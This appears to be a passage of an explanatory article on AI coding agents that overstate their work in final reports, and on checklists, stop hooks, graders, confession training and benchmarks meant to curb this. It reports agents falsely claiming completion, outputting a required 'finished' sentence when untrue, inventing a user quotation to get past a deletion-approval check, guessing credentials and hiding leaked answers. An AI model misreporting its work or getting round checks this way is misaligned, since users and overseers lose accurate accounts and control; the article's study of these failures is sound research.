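Vercel, a company that hosts websites, includes a similar block in a lesson on building a coding agent. The agent must list what it ran, what was blocked and what was unavailable, and must not "inflate partial verification into a blanket success claim". According to the lesson, models "fill in the gaps" unless a line forbids them to claim checks they haven't run.

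Instructions like these should work best against invented results. Yang and colleagues point out that guidance already asks agents to report the commands they ran, and that the usual problem is an agent claiming a broader outcome than its real action achieved. In one of their cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". A real check had found the service healthy, but it was still running the version without the fix. If the agent had audited its claim against its tool results, that check would have seemed to support the claim.

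Agents also sometimes fail to disclose information when directly asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test in which researchers set problems on the company's internal systems and made it easy for the answers to leak. When they asked the model to report any leaked information it saw, Mythos 5 still failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen some. When they described using a leak as "cheating" in another version of the prompt, every Claude model became less likely to mention that it had used one. A project file with threats about lying may therefore lead to less candid summaries than one with a calm request for a list of what didn't run, although failing to disclose a leaked answer isn't quite the same as failing to disclose unfinished work.

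### Checklists and exit sentences

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes a long struggle to make agents finish their work and report it honestly. He began by writing a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. It told the agent in strong terms to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early. Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped early anyway.

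He then gave the agent a checklist to complete before exiting, which included checking whether it had followed its instructions. This helped somewhat, and requiring a second agent to review the work helped more. But the agent still didn't follow the checklist properly until he added a stop hook, a small program that runs when an agent tries to finish. The hook sent the agent back to the checklist and let it exit only after it output a set sentence declaring that the work was finished and that it had covered every item on the list. The agent sometimes output the sentence when it was false.

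The weakness is that the hook checks what the agent says and not what it did, so an inflated summary can pass. Other checks of this kind have failed in the same way. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a hook that told Claude to reread a file of instructions and then output "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude usually did reread the file, but a section headed "Claude lied to me" describes an exception. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1 describes a check that required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 got past it by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but that figure covers all kinds of work, not just cases where an agent was trying to get past a check.

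Greenblatt had to close several loopholes. The agent would fix a few items on the checklist and skip the rest, so he made it restart the checklist each time. It still listed problems as known limitations, as it had in its replies to reviewers, and insistent instructions to fix them only partly helped. Any hint of urgency or mention of a budget gave it another reason to stop.

With Opus 4.6, the very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without a thorough checklist, the agent skipped parts of the task and only partly admitted it. He settled on a shorter list, had other agents check the work separately, and had a fresh agent do whatever they found missing. He says this mostly solves the problem, but it makes the work slower and more bloated, and the checking agents still get "somewhat tricked".

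This is one person's experience on unusually hard tasks, and he gives no counts. Anthropic's advice to developers agrees with parts of it. The company says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work, and that a separate agent with a fresh context tends to judge work better than the agent that did it. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic adds that it could delete many of its own earlier constraints and rely on the model's judgement, which suggests that a checklist tuned for one model may work less well on the next.

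Most of Greenblatt's measures also affect the summary indirectly, by getting the agent to do more of the job so that it has less to hide. The exception is the reviewer, which often told the agent that its write-up greatly oversold the results. The agent then toned it down.

### Training models to admit failure

Training might remove the habit of inflating summaries, while an instruction has to overcome it in every session. In the best-known attempt, OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and deception in ordinary use was less frequent afterward. With this reward, a false claim of success has to go undetected more often to score better on average than an admission of failure.

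The later GPT-5.6 models still did badly in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues found 219 reviews in which these models had missed a file. The models disclosed the gap in only 14 of them and claimed a complete review in 106 (48.4%).

One possible reason is that an impossible task gives the agent something definite to report, such as a missing image or a broken tool. In OverclaimBench, nothing is broken and the agent just stops reading. A model could learn from impossible tasks to report obstacles without learning to report its own shortcuts. This is a guess, because outsiders don't know how much of GPT-5's honesty training OpenAI repeated for GPT-5.6.

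If the guess is right, developers should also train agents on long, dull tasks that they can finish but tend to cut short. A program can check which files an agent opened, so a reward for accurate reports would be easy to compute. The rule would have to be stricter than OverclaimBench's, which counts a file as touched if the agent saw a single distinctive line. Under that rule, an agent in training would soon learn to touch every file with one broad text search.

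OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 to write confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and a grader scores that account only for honesty. Admitting a failure doesn't lower the main answer's score, so the model has no incentive to hide it in the confession. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. But the confession doesn't change the original answer. A coding agent's summary could still contain ticks and the words "production-ready" while the confession listed its faults, and this would help the user only if someone passed the confession on.

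Some developers try to shape a model's general character, or use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn to think of itself as a cheat. Greenblatt thought in April 2026 that such techniques had not overcome the problem in practice, but he could judge only by the finished models because he didn't know how much Anthropic had used each technique.

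The most fundamental remedy is to repair the tasks and graders. Anthropic described doing this for a related problem in its training for computer use, where the model operates a computer through its screen. A small share of the tasks showed a login page without giving the model a password, and training rewarded attempts that guessed one. When Anthropic built new tests without this flaw, Mythos 5.1 and every other production Claude model tried to guess credentials in 100% of attempts. The company then audited all of its computer-use environments, found that about half either rewarded some form of hacking or made it possible, and temporarily removed those from future runs.

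Anthropic was fixing cheating, not overselling. The episode is still relevant to the idea that agents learned to inflate their summaries because doing so swayed graders, since a fault in a small part of the training seems to have affected behavior on tasks without that fault. If a few environments gave full marks to false claims of completion, an auditor might have to read many transcripts to find them.

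### What the companies measure

Companies have started testing models for inflated self-assessment before releasing them. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic.

Anthropic's most relevant test measures "code summary honesty". The researchers took transcripts from earlier training runs that showed clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and in which the coding agent had misled the user in its final summary. They gave each transcript to a new model as if it were the model's own work, and asked it for a status report or a pull request description. The request was sometimes neutral and sometimes began with "Looks like you did a great job!"

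Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's commentary on the card, reports how often the models did not mention the failures. Within one company's models, the rate fell from 65.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

Anthropic's result is hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews. But Anthropic's test is much easier. Its transcripts contain obvious failures, while an agent in OverclaimBench has to notice that it never opened a file. The model in Anthropic's test is also describing another model's work, and it is answering a user's question. Greenblatt found that agents were most willing to admit they hadn't finished when a user asked. A summary that an agent writes unprompted when it stops work may be less honest.

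Anthropic calls these evaluations "toy" ones and says they are too short to represent the long sessions in which Claude is most likely to go wrong, though it believes the ranking of models carries over to real use. The same card lists cases from Mythos 5's work in which the model reported a production release as healthy without checking enough, and said it had tested something end to end when it hadn't.

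The card also describes a milder fault that a test for false claims would miss. Researchers asked for a median age from a dataset in which 2 of the 42 records had no age, and the existing code counted those people as aged 0. Opus 4.8 fixed the error and told the user how to undo the fix. Mythos 5 noticed the error and said that the zeros lowered the figures, but it kept them and called this a "convention". Everything it wrote was true, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the bug for a deliberate choice.

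In Anthropic's automated audit, described in the September card for Fable 5.1, the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

Greenblatt gives two reasons to distrust this kind of progress. Companies work to improve their scores on existing measures, so the scores may improve faster than the behaviour itself. Agents also oversell most on tasks near the limit of their ability, so as models improve, the rate of overselling on a fixed set of tasks falls even if the models are no more honest. In April he was fairly confident that within a year agents would mostly stop giving up early without good reason, but "pretty uncertain" about how much they would still oversell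 their work.

### Scoring the report apart from the work

Yang and colleagues propose giving an agent one score for the task and another for how accurately it reports its work. They would test a grader by showing it the same work with an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges too much. Only the reporting score should differ among the three.

Their example of a faithful report is a rewrite of the case in which an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, OpenCode, and the plugin then hung on the user's first try. The hedged version here is an invented one:

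| Report | Wording | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | The plugin "should start normally" | The problem is probably fixed, which is false |
| Faithful | "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms", followed by "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked" | One test passed, and the important one is still to come |
| Too hedged | Some changes may help, but it is hard to be sure of anything | Almost nothing |

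The faithful version is about as short as the others and still credits the agent with what it did. Yang's team suggests that whenever agents claim completion, they should likewise state which version of the work the claim describes, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and whatever remains unverified. In another of their cases, an agent reported "All clean" based on one line of linter output, which gave the number of files checked and ended "No fixes applied." Printing that line beside the claim would have let readers see that the linter had run, but not that it had found no errors.

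A grader that only penalizes false claims can reward agents for leaving out information. In the "7 locations updated" case, the agent had updated six. A report that mentioned none of the locations would contain no false claims, and neither would a hedged report that listed the six and flagged the seventh. The grader would score these two reports equally, although the first is useless. To prefer the second, it must also count how many of the seven locations the report describes correctly.

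Agents already show signs of saying too little. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic warns that the model may go quiet for minutes at a time or end with a message that covers only its last step. Anthropic also lists "caution that builds up" among the ways Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models. Neither fault necessarily comes from honesty training, but a reward that made confident claims risky would push agents further in the same direction.

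Rewarding faithful reports also requires a grader that can recognise them, and agents may learn to exploit its mistakes. Even the detector that Yang's team built misses about 13% of unfaithful claims, and about 9% of its alarms are false. It caught an agent claiming that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. GPT-6 Astra missed this without the team's taxonomy. But the detector also flagged an agent for saying that a standard installation command had created a certain file. The command always creates that file, though the agent hadn't checked.

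A detector with these error rates would be very useful to a human reviewer, but using it as a source of reward is riskier. Agents would have a reason to shift towards claims it misses, and the false alarms would train them to run pointless checks or leave out things that are plainly true. A company that used its own model as the judge would also have to watch for leniency towards its own models, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

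Yang's team also wants to run such a check before the user sees the report and send any discrepancies back to the agent. They haven't yet tried this or trained an agent on the detector's output, so they can't say whether agents that report more plainly would finish less work.
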